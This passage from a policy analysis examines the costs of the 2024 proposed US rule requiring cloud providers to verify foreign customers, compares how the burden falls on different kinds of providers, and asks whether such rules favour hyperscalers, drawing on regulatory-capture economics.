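The 2024 proposed rule combines duties that a hyperscaler already performs with others that it would have to build almost from nothing.

| Duty in the 2024 proposed rule | For a hyperscaler | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect names, addresses, emails, telephone numbers and payment details | Mostly routine | Sign-up forms already ask for nearly all of this |
| Verify the identity of foreign customers | Routine for large contracts, new for most online accounts | AWS checks documents in India because the law requires it |
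| Find and verify foreign owners of 25 percent or more | Largely new | Payment checks and AWS's Indian procedure don't identify owners |
| Make sure foreign resellers verify their customers | Largely new | Chinese universities could reach AWS and Azure through intermediaries |
| Report foreign customers who train large AI models | Partly new | Providers know their largest customers, but not always what they are computing |
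| Certify the program each year and count failed verifications | New | A provider can't count failures where it doesn't verify |

Verifying who owns each customer would probably be the biggest change. A large provider can find out who owns a customer that spends $50 million a year, and its credit and legal staff may already have asked, but it can't check every foreign customer that spends $50 a month by hand. AWS's sign-up procedures support BSA's claim that such checks went far beyond existing practice.

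Resellers would also be difficult because a hyperscaler would have to judge whether each foreign reseller was checking customers honestly. It can change its own forms in a few months, but it sells through thousands of other companies, and a reseller that earns a commission on every sale has little reason to turn customers away.

Existing practice is therefore much closer to KY3C than to the government's draft, because providers already know many users of powerful models through contracts. By supporting KY3C, Microsoft accepted a legal duty to do largely what it already did, except for users who come through resellers. The draft would have extended identity checks to ordinary foreign customers, about whom the largest providers know little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card.

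## What would verification cost, and which providers would it hurt?

Verification would hurt providers that have many foreign customers who each spend little, because a check takes about as long for a $5 server as for a $500 one. Small web hosts and marketplaces for AI chips would be hurt most. For a neocloud with a few very large contracts, verification would cost little relative to revenue, even though the company is much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft. A provider's size also matters, but the government's figures suggest it matters much less once a provider opens about a thousand foreign accounts a year.

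### The Commerce Department's estimate

Commerce expected the 2024 proposed rule to cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with start-up costs spread over ten years. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security based the estimate on the staff time it expected each task to take. It valued an hour of an operations manager's work at $118 and an hour of a lawyer's at $157, double the average wage for each job to allow for benefits and overhead.

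| Task | How often | Cost per provider |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the rule | Once | $1,806 |
| Write the customer identification program | Once | $9,440 |
| Check new accounts | Every year | $3,894 to $38,940 |
| Update the program | Every year | $4,872 to $39,624 |
| Certify the program to Commerce | Every year | $1,729 to $3,617 |
| Teach foreign resellers about the rule | Once, if it has any | $15,730 |
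| Process reports on foreign resellers and AI training | Every year, if it has foreign resellers | $4,084 to $11,000 |

The range is so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it counted 25 providers and no resellers, and assumed five of the 25 had already done the work. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 US firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud infrastructure. This makes the number of companies that would have to pay for compliance about 90 times larger. The rest of the difference comes mostly from assuming 1,000 new accounts per provider instead of 100, and three program updates a year instead of one.

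The figures for a single provider are therefore more useful than the totals. After start-up costs, a provider without foreign resellers would pay between about $10,500 and $82,000 a year. Even the higher figure is less than the cost of one full-time employee at Commerce's rates.

Commerce did not count the cost of software for checking documents, secure storage for the records or sales lost to foreign competitors. It counted the work of checking new accounts, but the draft also called for periodic checks that existing customers' information was still accurate. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce how many foreign customers they had not yet verified and when they would verify them. A company with hundreds of thousands of old accounts could face a large backlog.

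The estimate may be furthest off for the largest providers. Commerce assumed at most 1,000 new accounts per provider each year, which is far too low for AWS or Microsoft. Only the providers know how many foreign resellers they have, so Commerce assigned the same 130 hours for teaching them to every provider that had any, even though a hyperscaler might have hundreds and a small host only one.

Commerce considered exempting small firms and decided against it. It described the market as "dominated by four large providers" but could not tell how many small ones there were. It argued that attackers could use an unregulated small provider to reach wider networks. That is reasonable, because attackers would soon learn which hosts did not check their customers. But the decision left a ten-person hosting company with the same basic duties as Amazon. The only relief was a general instruction that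 each program should suit the provider's size, products and risks.

### How much of a handicap is size?

Some of the work takes about the same time regardless of how many customers a provider has. Commerce estimated that the average provider would spend 91 hours a year updating and certifying its program. Checking each new foreign account would take another 20 minutes, including record-keeping. Dividing the 91 hours by the number of new foreign accounts a provider opens in a year gives a rough measure of how much being small disadvantages it.

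| New foreign accounts a year | Share of the 91 hours per account | Total time per account | Approximate cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 minutes | 75 minutes | $156 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 minutes | 25.5 minutes | $51 |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 20.5 minutes | $40 |
| 1,000,000 | A third of a second | 20 minutes | $39 |

The provider with 100 accounts pays four times as much per account as the one with a million, while a provider with 1,000 accounts pays only $12 more per account than the largest. The smallest provider's total bill is modest, at about $15,600 a year, or three weeks of one person's work. Learning about the rule and writing the first program would add a one-time 92 hours.

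The 91 hours could be too low, because Commerce took the middle of its range for a single update and a single certification. At the top of the range, with three long updates a year, the fixed work would come to 341 hours. A provider with 100 foreign accounts would then need almost four hours per account, while one with 1,000 would need about 40 minutes. The handicap would be larger and extend to bigger providers, but it would still nearly disappear at 10,000 accounts.

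The disadvantage for small providers would depend much more on who can afford to automate the checks than on the annual paperwork. At 20 minutes each, a million checks would take about 333,000 hours and cost $39 million a year, so a hyperscaler would have a strong reason to let software read the documents and send only doubtful cases to its staff. If this cut the average staff time to one minute per check, a provider that checked 1,000 accounts by hand would spend about 25 times as long on each account as the hyperscaler.

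### What smaller providers said

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) represents more than 100 brands in web hosting, data centers, domain names and cloud infrastructure, most of them small or medium-sized. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), it asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal and disputed nearly every part of the cost estimate.

The coalition first disputed Commerce's count of companies. It thought 25 providers was implausibly few and telecommunications resellers were the wrong group to add. The Census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting was a better match, and it had over 17,000 firms in 2021. Many of those firms would probably fall outside the rule, since processing a client's data is different from renting out a server. But the category includes ordinary web hosts, which Commerce's count largely missed.

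The coalition also objected to the assumption of 100 to 1,000 new accounts per provider each year, for which Commerce gave no evidence. It cited nearly 200 million live websites and over a billion users of virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt internet traffic and hide where it comes from. These totals don't show how many foreign accounts a typical provider opens, because a website may stay with one host for years and a host may have anywhere from a few dozen customers to thousands. Still, a busy self-service host could easily exceed 1,000 new accounts a year, which is only about three a day.

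The coalition considered Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check far too low, citing a 2022 survey of global banks by the software company Fenergo. The banks took 31 to 210 days to complete a KYC review and spent $500 to $4,500 on it. Nearly all had 500 to 3,000 full-time staff for this work.

This comparison is weak. Most of the banks carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, so even a bank with 500 staff completed at most eight per employee. At that pace, staff are investigating a company's business and the sources of its money, not just matching a customer's name to a passport. Fenergo also sells software meant to make such reviews cheaper, so it benefits when they look expensive. The bank figures may be a fair guide to the cost of fully investigating a large AI customer, but a poor one for checking someone who wants to run a small website.

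The coalition had more relevant evidence from one of its own members, which estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a customer identification program. Most sign-up systems collect only what the provider needs to send a bill. To check identity documents, a provider would have to hire a verification company, connect its software to the sign-up page and build secure storage for the results. Engineers doing this work would have less time for new products.

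The $1 million estimate comes from one unnamed company and was submitted by an opponent of the rule, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is right, the smallest providers could avoid most of the cost by checking customers by hand. Spread over five years, $1 million is $200,000 a year, enough for about 5,000 manual checks at Commerce's rate. A host that opened 500 foreign accounts a year could have an employee check them all for less than $20,000. Medium-sized hosts may be hurt most, because they have too many customers to check by hand but much less revenue than a hyperscaler to pay for software.

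But manual checks are slow, and someone in Jakarta who wants a server tonight may not wait until an office in Ohio opens in the morning. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that few customers have electronic identification, so staff would have to examine identity papers and company registrations remotely and in many languages. It expected substantial delays, which would make American providers less attractive abroad.

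A host would have to pay for the checks and could also lose customers because of them. Suppose it opens 10,000 foreign accounts a year and each customer pays $20 a month. The accounts would bring in at most $2.4 million in their first year, and manual checks would cost about $390,000, or 16 percent of that. If one customer in ten gave up during the check, the host would lose up to another $240,000 in sales. A hyperscaler with an instant automated check would keep more of those customers, and so would a foreign host with no check.

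The i2Coalition had a stronger argument about owners. A customer may regard the names of its owners as a business secret. Suppose an Estonian startup belongs to two investment funds, one of them in Luxembourg. The provider would have to find out whether any individual behind the funds controls at least 25 percent of the startup, verify that person, and require the startup to report new owners. An employee probably could not do this in 20 minutes. The 20-minute average could still be about right for a host whose foreign customers are nearly all individuals, since individuals have no owners to trace.

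Legal risk would also weigh more heavily on small firms. The coalition said providers could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and that Commerce had not explained how much checking was enough. The draft called for "risk-based" procedures but did not say, for example, what would satisfy Commerce that a customer renting a cheap server was American. A large company can ask its own lawyers and add extra checks to be safe, while a small one has to guess. The coalition acknowledged that large providers might find ways to comply over time, but thought smaller ones would face "far greater legal risk."

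The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that the cost would be prohibitive for new companies, and it expected providers to need entirely new compliance teams. But new companies could build identity checks into their first sign-up page and would have no existing customers to verify, while an older host would have to redesign its systems and write to everyone it already served. The rule would probably hurt established small hosts more than well-funded newcomers.

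### Which business models would suffer most?

A check costs about the same whatever the customer spends, so the amount each customer pays often matters more than the provider's total revenue.

DigitalOcean, one of the largest self-service hosts, sells simple servers to developers and small businesses, some for only a few dollars a month. It reported more than 600,000 customers in its 2024 annual report, and most of its revenue came from outside the United States. If a foreign customer pays $5 a month, a $39 check uses up nearly eight months of revenue, before electricity or equipment. Free trials, which the draft also covered, would be worse, because the host would pay for the check and might never earn anything from the customer. DigitalOcean is probably large enough to automate its checks, but hundreds of smaller hosts with similar prices are not.

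VPN companies could be in an even worse position. Their customers usually pay a few dollars a month, and many are paying for privacy. The i2Coalition feared that Commerce's definition of IaaS, which included "proxy services", might cover VPNs, even though VPN customers can't run their own software on the company's machines.

**GPU marketplaces.** Some companies, such as Vast.ai, run websites where owners of graphics processors (GPUs) rent them to strangers. A student may rent one chip for an afternoon and spend less than an identity check costs. The draft covered services owned by an American or operated in the United States, but if a Polish owner rents out a machine in Warsaw through an American marketplace, it is unclear whether the marketplace would have to verify the renter. A cautious marketplace would check everyone, while its foreign competitors would not.

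**Resellers.** A reseller earns the difference between what it pays the provider and what it charges its customers, so even a small extra cost can take much of its profit. The i2Coalition described customer information as an asset that resellers closely guard, and warned that the rule could force them to share it with their suppliers. The draft did not plainly require this, since an American reseller could have run its own verification program. But a reseller that left the checks to its supplier would be giving its customer list to a company that might want to sell to those customers directly.

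Neoclouds with a few large contracts can investigate every major customer thoroughly at little cost. CoreWeave's prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing showed that Microsoft provided 62 percent of the company's 2024 revenue and that its two largest customers together provided 77 percent. If such a company had 20 major customers and each investigation cost $4,500, the highest figure in the bank survey, the total would be $90,000. By comparison, CoreWeave's 2 percent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026 was worth more than $3 billion.

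Neoclouds would have more reason to worry about losing a contract than about the cost of checks. ITIF argued that foreign customers don't want the US government to know how and why they use cloud services, since their work may involve trade secrets. If a foreign AI developer refused to let its provider report a training run, a neocloud could lose a tenth of its revenue, while losing the same contract would barely affect a hyperscaler's revenue. This risk comes from the duty to report AI training, which has since lost its legal basis.

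Some neoclouds, such as Lambda and Nebius, sign large contracts but also rent chips by the hour to people who sign up online, and those customers would cost as much to check as a small host's. Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam and a data center in Finland. Its American operations would have fallen under the draft, but its European ones probably would not have, so it could have served some foreign customers without the checks that CoreWeave would have needed.

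| Type of provider | Typical customers | Main difficulty | Likely burden relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service host | Many small accounts, often foreign | Cost of each check and lost sign-ups | High |
| GPU marketplace | Many short rentals | The same, and unclear responsibility for other people's machines | High |
| Reseller | Varies | Thin profits and dependence on a supplier | Medium to high |
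| Neocloud with large contracts | A few companies | Possible loss of a foreign contract | Low |
| Hyperscaler | All kinds | Huge number of accounts and foreign resellers | Low |

Hyperscalers would probably pay the most in dollars, since they have the most foreign accounts and resellers, but they would also find the cost easiest to absorb. These are estimates from prices and customer numbers, because no US provider has yet had to run a verification program of this kind.

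### Hyperscalers as customers of neoclouds

Microsoft competes with CoreWeave for AI developers and was also its largest customer in 2024. Microsoft could not build data centers fast enough to meet demand, so it rented capacity from other companies. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius for chips in a New Jersey data center, and two months later it announced a multibillion-dollar agreement with Lambda.

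These contracts make Microsoft less likely to want a rule that would drive neoclouds out of business. If CoreWeave or Nebius failed, Microsoft could lose chips it needs for its own customers. A rule that raised its suppliers' costs might also raise the prices Microsoft pays when it renews the contracts.

Microsoft has more reason to protect some parts of a neocloud's business than others. It benefits when Nebius supplies it with chips, but not when Nebius sells directly to a startup that might otherwise use Azure. Identity checks would add almost nothing to the cost of selling to Microsoft, whose identity is not in doubt, but much more to the cost of selling to a thousand startups. A neocloud might respond by renting more of its chips to hyperscalers, which would then find and check the final customers. It would stay in business, but more as a supplier to the hyperscalers than as a competitor.

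The effect would probably be small for the largest neoclouds, which already prefer big contracts because these help them borrow money for chips. It could matter more for a young company that hopes to start with many small customers and grow, since it has no hyperscaler contract to rely on while it pays for customer checks.

### Adopting another provider's program

A reseller that adopted its original provider's program, as the draft allowed, would avoid most of the work of writing and updating its own, but would still have to check each customer. Commerce estimates that updates take about 70 of the 91 hours and certification takes the rest, so a reseller with 100 foreign accounts would spend about 13 minutes per account instead of 55 if it only had to certify.

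In *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, which Microsoft partly funded, Kelly and Saade (2025) suggested that the original provider could go further and run the identification program for its resellers as a service. The same could apply to the abuse-deterrence exemption, since a reseller usually knows who its customers are but can't see what they do on the machines, and would need the original provider to watch for suspicious activity.

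The option has two drawbacks for competition. The original provider could refuse its consent or charge a high price for it, and Commerce proposed no limit on either. Small hosts that own their servers could not use the option, because it was only for companies that do nothing but resell. Such a host might find it cheaper to close its data center and resell AWS, which would leave AWS with one fewer independent competitor.

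Commerce could have opened the option to every small provider and required large ones to offer it on equal terms. It could also have barred the original provider from using the customer data for sales. The draft called for programs to restrict identity records to employees who needed to see them, but it did not specifically address this conflict.

### Shared verification services

An independent company could check customers for many small hosts and tell each host only whether a person had passed. The hosts would then share the cost of the software over millions of checks, as a hyperscaler can on its own, without giving their customer lists to a competitor. Identity-checking companies already do similar work for banks and online marketplaces, often for no more than a few dollars per person, though checking who owns a foreign company costs more.

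At $3 a check, the host in the earlier example would pay $30,000 for its 10,000 foreign accounts instead of $390,000. It would still have to connect the service to its sign-up page, which the i2Coalition's member thought would take a year. Ready-made connections for the most common hosting software could make that work much cheaper, and small hosts are more likely than large ones to use such software unchanged.

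A shared service could also let customers verify their identity once and use the result with several providers. That would reduce delays, but it would concentrate the privacy risk in one large store of identity documents unless the service deleted them after each check and kept only the result. The draft would have partly allowed this deletion, because providers could have kept a description of a document instead of a copy.

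### Clearer rules and more time

The i2Coalition asked for safe harbors, which are published steps that would protect a provider from penalties if it followed them. These would help small firms more than large ones, because they would replace much of the legal advice that small firms can't afford. Commerce had asked whether it should refer to existing federal guidelines on digital identity, which could have served as a starting point. Attackers would also be able to read exactly what they have to get past, so the government would need to revise the steps regularly.

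For AI training, the coalition wanted providers to be allowed to rely on a customer's own statement about its model. Small providers would then not have to hire AI experts, but the proposal has the same weakness as BSA's plan for customers to file their own reports.

Later deadlines would help mainly with start-up costs. Commerce planned to give providers up to a year to bring foreign resellers into compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted providers to have at least two years to build an identification program after Commerce ruled on their exemption applications. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed pausing the one-year deadline while providers made a good-faith attempt to set up an anti-abuse program. Small firms would gain the most from the pause, since they could least afford to build both programs.

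Commerce could also have set a later deadline for small hosts than for large ones. By the time they had to comply, verification companies would have gained experience and perhaps lowered their prices. But in the meantime, attackers could move to the hosts that did not yet have to verify customers, and the annual costs would be the same once the deadline passed.

The rule could also have been introduced in stages. In its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised Commerce to proceed only with customer identification for now and to refine it with providers. For a neocloud, this would have delayed the duty most likely to lose it a contract. It would have done little for a self-service host, whose main cost is the identity checks.

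### Covering fewer providers or customers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested varying providers' duties by size, complexity, products and risk. It wanted the Commerce Department to sort companies using the Census Bureau's industry codes. Lighter duties would lower costs for small hosts, but they would also run into Commerce's objection that attackers would go wherever the checks were weakest. The industry codes are also a doubtful way to sort companies, since Commerce and the i2Coalition disagreed about which code cloud providers belong to.

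The Chamber also proposed checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting customers from allies and major trading partners. A host with mostly European and Canadian customers would then have very few people to verify. But an attacker could avoid verification by giving a false German address, just as they could with a false American one under the original draft.

ITIF wanted to reverse the system by giving providers with good security a broad, dependable exemption and placing extra duties only on those that did too little against attackers. A careful small host would then have almost no new costs. But small providers are more likely to lack good protection, so they might make up most of those with extra duties. The government would also have to judge the security of thousands of companies. Commerce had budgeted $409,200 a year for reviewing providers' notifications,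 enough to pay about two officials.

A threshold based on computing power, such as the one Egan and Heim proposed, would do the most to protect small hosts. If only customers who rented enough chips to train a leading AI model needed a check, DigitalOcean's ordinary customers and nearly everyone on a GPU marketplace would be exempt. A neocloud might have to investigate a few dozen companies, most of which it would already know from contract negotiations. A small host would only need to confirm that no customer was close to the threshold, and many could do so by showing that they don't own enough chips to reach it.

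The threshold should apply to the customer's use, not the provider's size. Otherwise a large AI developer could avoid the checks by renting from a small neocloud. A threshold still can't replace checks aimed at hackers who rent cheap servers, and those checks would fall on the accounts that cost the most to verify relative to the revenue they bring in.

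## When does a costly rule help the largest firms?

A costly rule helps a large firm when the firm can gain more by raising its prices, or by winning customers from rivals, than it spends on complying. Higher costs for its rivals are not enough. Customer verification would probably take a larger share of a small web host's revenue than of Amazon's, but Amazon could still lose money on the rule if its prices stayed the same.

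### Regulation that an industry acquires

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry could ask the government for cash, but new companies would soon arrive to share it, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He noted that the US aviation regulator had not allowed any new major airline since it was created in 1938, and that the federal deposit insurer had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 percent.

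Voters let this happen because each of them loses too little to study the issue, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign. Customers who can organize are harder to exploit. For example, livestock farmers were veterinarians' main customers, and Stigler found that US states with many such farmers were slower to license veterinarians. Cloud providers sell to banks, retailers and manufacturers that have their own lobbyists, so by the same logic the providers would struggle to obtain a rule that raised prices much for those customers.

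Stigler's evidence was uneven. State weight limits on trucks in the 1930s matched the interests of farmers and railroads fairly well, but in his study of when states licensed 11 occupations, more than half of the relationships were too weak to be statistically significant. He also found that politics can favor small firms, so regulation that serves an industry doesn't necessarily serve its largest firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent.

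A rule that an industry opposed and whose cost it could not pass on would be evidence against Stigler's theory. He accepted that such rules exist, citing special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but called them exceptional and claimed that his theory explained them too. That makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any rule benefits someone. A ProMarket article on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's essay lists five weaknesses in the essay, the first of which is overclaiming.

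The economist Sam Peltzman offered a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. A rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large established firms can bear the cost of the trials far better than small ones. On this view, a rule can create a regulatory moat, or barrier to competition, even when nobody designed the rule for that purpose.

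### The condition for a profit

A company can also gain from a measure that raises its competitors' costs more than its own, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives the example of the aluminum company Alcoa, which in 1914 allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers. Government rules can have the same effect. Salop and Scheffman (1983) noted in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing a dominant firm almost nothing.

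They compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. That firm may never recover its losses. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if every rival survives, because higher-cost rivals produce less and charge more.

Salop and Scheffman modeled a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. Each rival expands until the cost of supplying one more unit equals the market price. If a rule raises that cost, the rivals supply less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, measured at its original level of sales:

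Gain = (price rise × units sold) − (added cost per unit × units sold)

Suppose a large firm sells 100 units. A new rule raises its cost by $1 a unit and its rivals' cost by $4.

| Price rise per unit | Large firm's extra revenue | Large firm's added cost | Large firm's result | Rivals' result per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 | Loses $100 | Lose $4 |
| $1 | $100 | $100 | Breaks even | Lose $3 |
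| $2 | $200 | $100 | Gains $100 | Lose $2 |

The rule puts rivals at the same $3-a-unit disadvantage in every row, so whether the large firm gains depends only on the price. When it does gain, customers pay for it through a higher price.

In the model, the size of the price rise depends on how rivals and customers respond to price. Let *s* be the extra amount that rivals would supply if the price went up by $1, and *d* the amount that customers would stop buying. If the dominant firm keeps its sales constant, then:

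Price rise = rivals' added cost × *s* / (*s* + *d*)

If *s* and *d* are equal, the market price rises by $2, half of the rivals' $4. If *d* is three times as large as *s*, the price rises by $1 and the large firm breaks even. If customers can get unlimited supplies elsewhere at the old price, the price does not change.

Whether a cost is fixed or variable also matters. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns variable costs, which grow with sales. An annual certificate costs a host the same whether it has 500 customers or 5,000, so it does not make the next customer more expensive to serve. Such a fixed cost affects prices mainly by driving some firms out of the market or discouraging new ones from entering. The 2024 proposed rule would have imposed both fixed and variable costs.

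A large firm could also gain from the rule if prices stayed the same, by taking over its rivals' customers. If the firm in the example sold 60 more units and earned $2 on each after compliance costs, the extra $120 would turn its $100 loss into a $20 gain. But the firm would need spare capacity to serve those customers, and Microsoft has lacked it.

### Who sets the price of a rented server?

Small rivals' costs determine the market price only if customers need those rivals' output and can't buy a substitute elsewhere. If another hyperscaler or a foreign host would serve the same customers at the old price, a small American host has to absorb the cost of verification or lose the business. Its higher costs then don't allow AWS or Microsoft to charge more.

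Most of the checks in the 2024 draft would have applied to foreign customers, and European and Asian hosts could have kept selling to those customers without the checks. An American hyperscaler that raised its prices would have risked losing them. Its position would have been close to the first row of the table, with added costs and no higher price to cover them. American customers have fewer reasons to look abroad, but the draft mostly required providers to record these customers' details, which is cheap. The three largest providers also compete with one another for American customers, and each would have faced similar costs.

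Neoclouds put pressure on hyperscalers' prices for AI chips, but customer verification would hardly change prices for large contracts. It would affect prices more for chips rented by the hour, though foreign marketplaces would again limit any rise.

The license in Microsoft's 2023 plan could have had a much larger effect. If only a few companies had qualified, and the excluded ones had supplied much of the capacity, the licensed companies could have charged much more. The theory of raising rivals' costs therefore explains support for licensing better than it explains support for identity checks.

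The theory would be less likely to apply in a particular case if prices stayed flat after the rule took effect, if compliance costs were as high for the dominant firm as for its rivals, or if the dominant firm opposed the versions of the rule that would hurt its rivals most. Nobody has measured how cloud verification affects prices, because the United States has never required it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

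In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to get rid of expensive rules, but found that some of them were afraid he would succeed.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws because they object to drinking, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, don't need to cooperate with the Baptists, but they support the same laws because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed.

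Yandle thought officials also had reasons to choose expensive rules. A simple requirement that applies equally to everyone leaves fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce and looks fair. For example, regulators told petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a single target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for less money. Such uniform rules can be hard on small firms even if no large firm asked for them.

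The theory predicts that costly rules last when they have both moral backers and commercial ones, the "bootleggers". It would fail for a rule that one group won alone or that the bootleggers opposed. The 2024 draft fits the theory badly because the hyperscalers' associations and several privacy groups objected to it. Checks on the few customers who train the most powerful models fit better, because Microsoft and independent researchers such as Egan and Heim supported them in 2023. That agreement doesn't prove that Microsoft was a bootlegger, since a company may share the researchers' worries and also expect to profit.

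Yandle also described how such coalitions end. New technology can make a protective rule useless to the firms it protects, as microwave and satellite links did to the rules behind AT&T's telephone monopoly. The public may also decide, based on new information, that it gains less than it pays. Checks based on computing power could lose their moral backers in this way if dangerous models come to need less of it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his original theory "perhaps novel but crude". It identifies who might support a rule, but it can't measure how much each supporter contributed.

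### Europe's data protection law

Regulators began enforcing the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Several studies have examined whether it helped large firms.

For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, appearing to each site as a French user. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and other services. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

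By the end of the year, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but concentration in advertising, which had first jumped by 25.3 percent, was still 6.3 percent higher. Weak enforcement may explain some of the recovery, because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean comparison group, so their short-term results are more reliable than their long-term ones. Google and Facebook clearly gained market share for a while, but the researchers did not observe prices, so the study can't show whether the two companies also met Salop and Scheffman's condition for a profit.

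The websites could get into legal trouble for sharing data with a careless vendor, which gave them a reason to drop small vendors. Most cloud customers would not have had that reason to drop small providers, because the 2024 draft would not have punished them for choosing a careless one. Hyperscalers and their foreign resellers are a closer parallel, since a hyperscaler that had to answer for its resellers' checks might well have kept a few large resellers and dropped the rest.

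Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, compared the profit margins of European and American companies from 2014 to 2018. Margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and small and medium-sized firms did worst.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used data on 276,638 companies outside the EU whose sales to European consumers varied widely. Among technology firms, greater exposure to those consumers was associated with a 2.1 percent fall in profits and no change in sales, which suggests that the damage came from compliance costs. Smaller companies bore most of the damage, which faded after about a year. Frey and Presidente did not claim to have proved that the EU's privacy law caused the fall. In an earlier VoxEU article, *How data privacy regulation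 shaped firm performance globally*, they reported no significant effect on the largest technology companies and a fall in profits at small information technology firms that was twice the average for the whole sample.

Verification would probably produce a similar difference between large and small providers, for the reasons in the previous section. But the largest companies in these profit studies mostly avoided harm rather than gained, and a firm that expects a rule to leave it unharmed has no strong reason to lobby for it.

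*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud provider, covering tens of thousands of customers, to compare EU firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the American firms and used 15 percent less computing power. The paper estimates that the law raised the cost of using data by 22 percent on average, and by less for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend.

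These figures describe cloud customers, so they can't predict what providers would pay to verify identities. They do show that a cloud company can lose business when a rule burdens its customers. They also show that a large percentage increase in a minor expense may add little to total costs.

One of the researchers, Mert Demirer, suggested to MIT Sloan that lawmakers consider exemptions based on firm size. Such exemptions would be fairly safe in privacy law, since a small manufacturer may hold little sensitive data. But Commerce decided against one for cloud providers because attackers could exploit it.

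### Banks

Banking is the obvious comparison for cloud KYC, but it offers limited evidence that customer checks favor large firms. Peltzman blamed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 for the exit of many smaller banks, arguing that they could not bear the administrative costs as easily as large ones. But Dodd-Frank covered far more than customer checks, including banks' capital and trading, and American banks had been merging for decades before it passed. The fall in the number of small banks also doesn't show how much each bank spent on compliance, or how much of that was for identifying customers.

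Stigler's example of the deposit insurer is a closer match for the proposal to have an AI agency license clouds. The insurer limited new banks by deciding which ones could have insurance, much as the agency could have limited new clouds by deciding which ones got a license. A customer identification program doesn't let officials decide who may enter the business.

### Research on influence over AI policy

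AI policy experts seem to worry more that large companies will weaken rules than that they will seek strict ones to keep out competitors, as many people who write about regulatory capture in AI expect. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, draws on 17 interviews with policy specialists in January and February 2024. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies would use AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One thought AI developers were not yet seeking rules to shield themselves from competitors because their products were not yet a commercial success. The other thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

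The first of these reasons is weaker now that AI products have more than a billion users. The second applies to developing the largest models, not to running a web host, which takes far less money. The sample was also small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

The interviews are most useful for the range of motives they uncovered. One expert thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public health and safety. A former congressional staff member thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would spare them new spending and force competitors to meet the same standard. These two aims are compatible, since a company may want a rule that matches its systems partly because other companies lack them.

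Wei and colleagues defined capture as a policy that both harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A company that persuades officials to drop a useless rule has influenced policy without capturing it, so the industry's opposition to the 2024 draft is not by itself evidence of capture. Most of the people the researchers interviewed did not think companies had yet captured US AI policy.

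Newer work also finds that companies mostly resist regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The most common patterns included the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. The count covers what articles reported around major political events, when arguments over new rules were most intense, and doesn't measure how often the influence worked.

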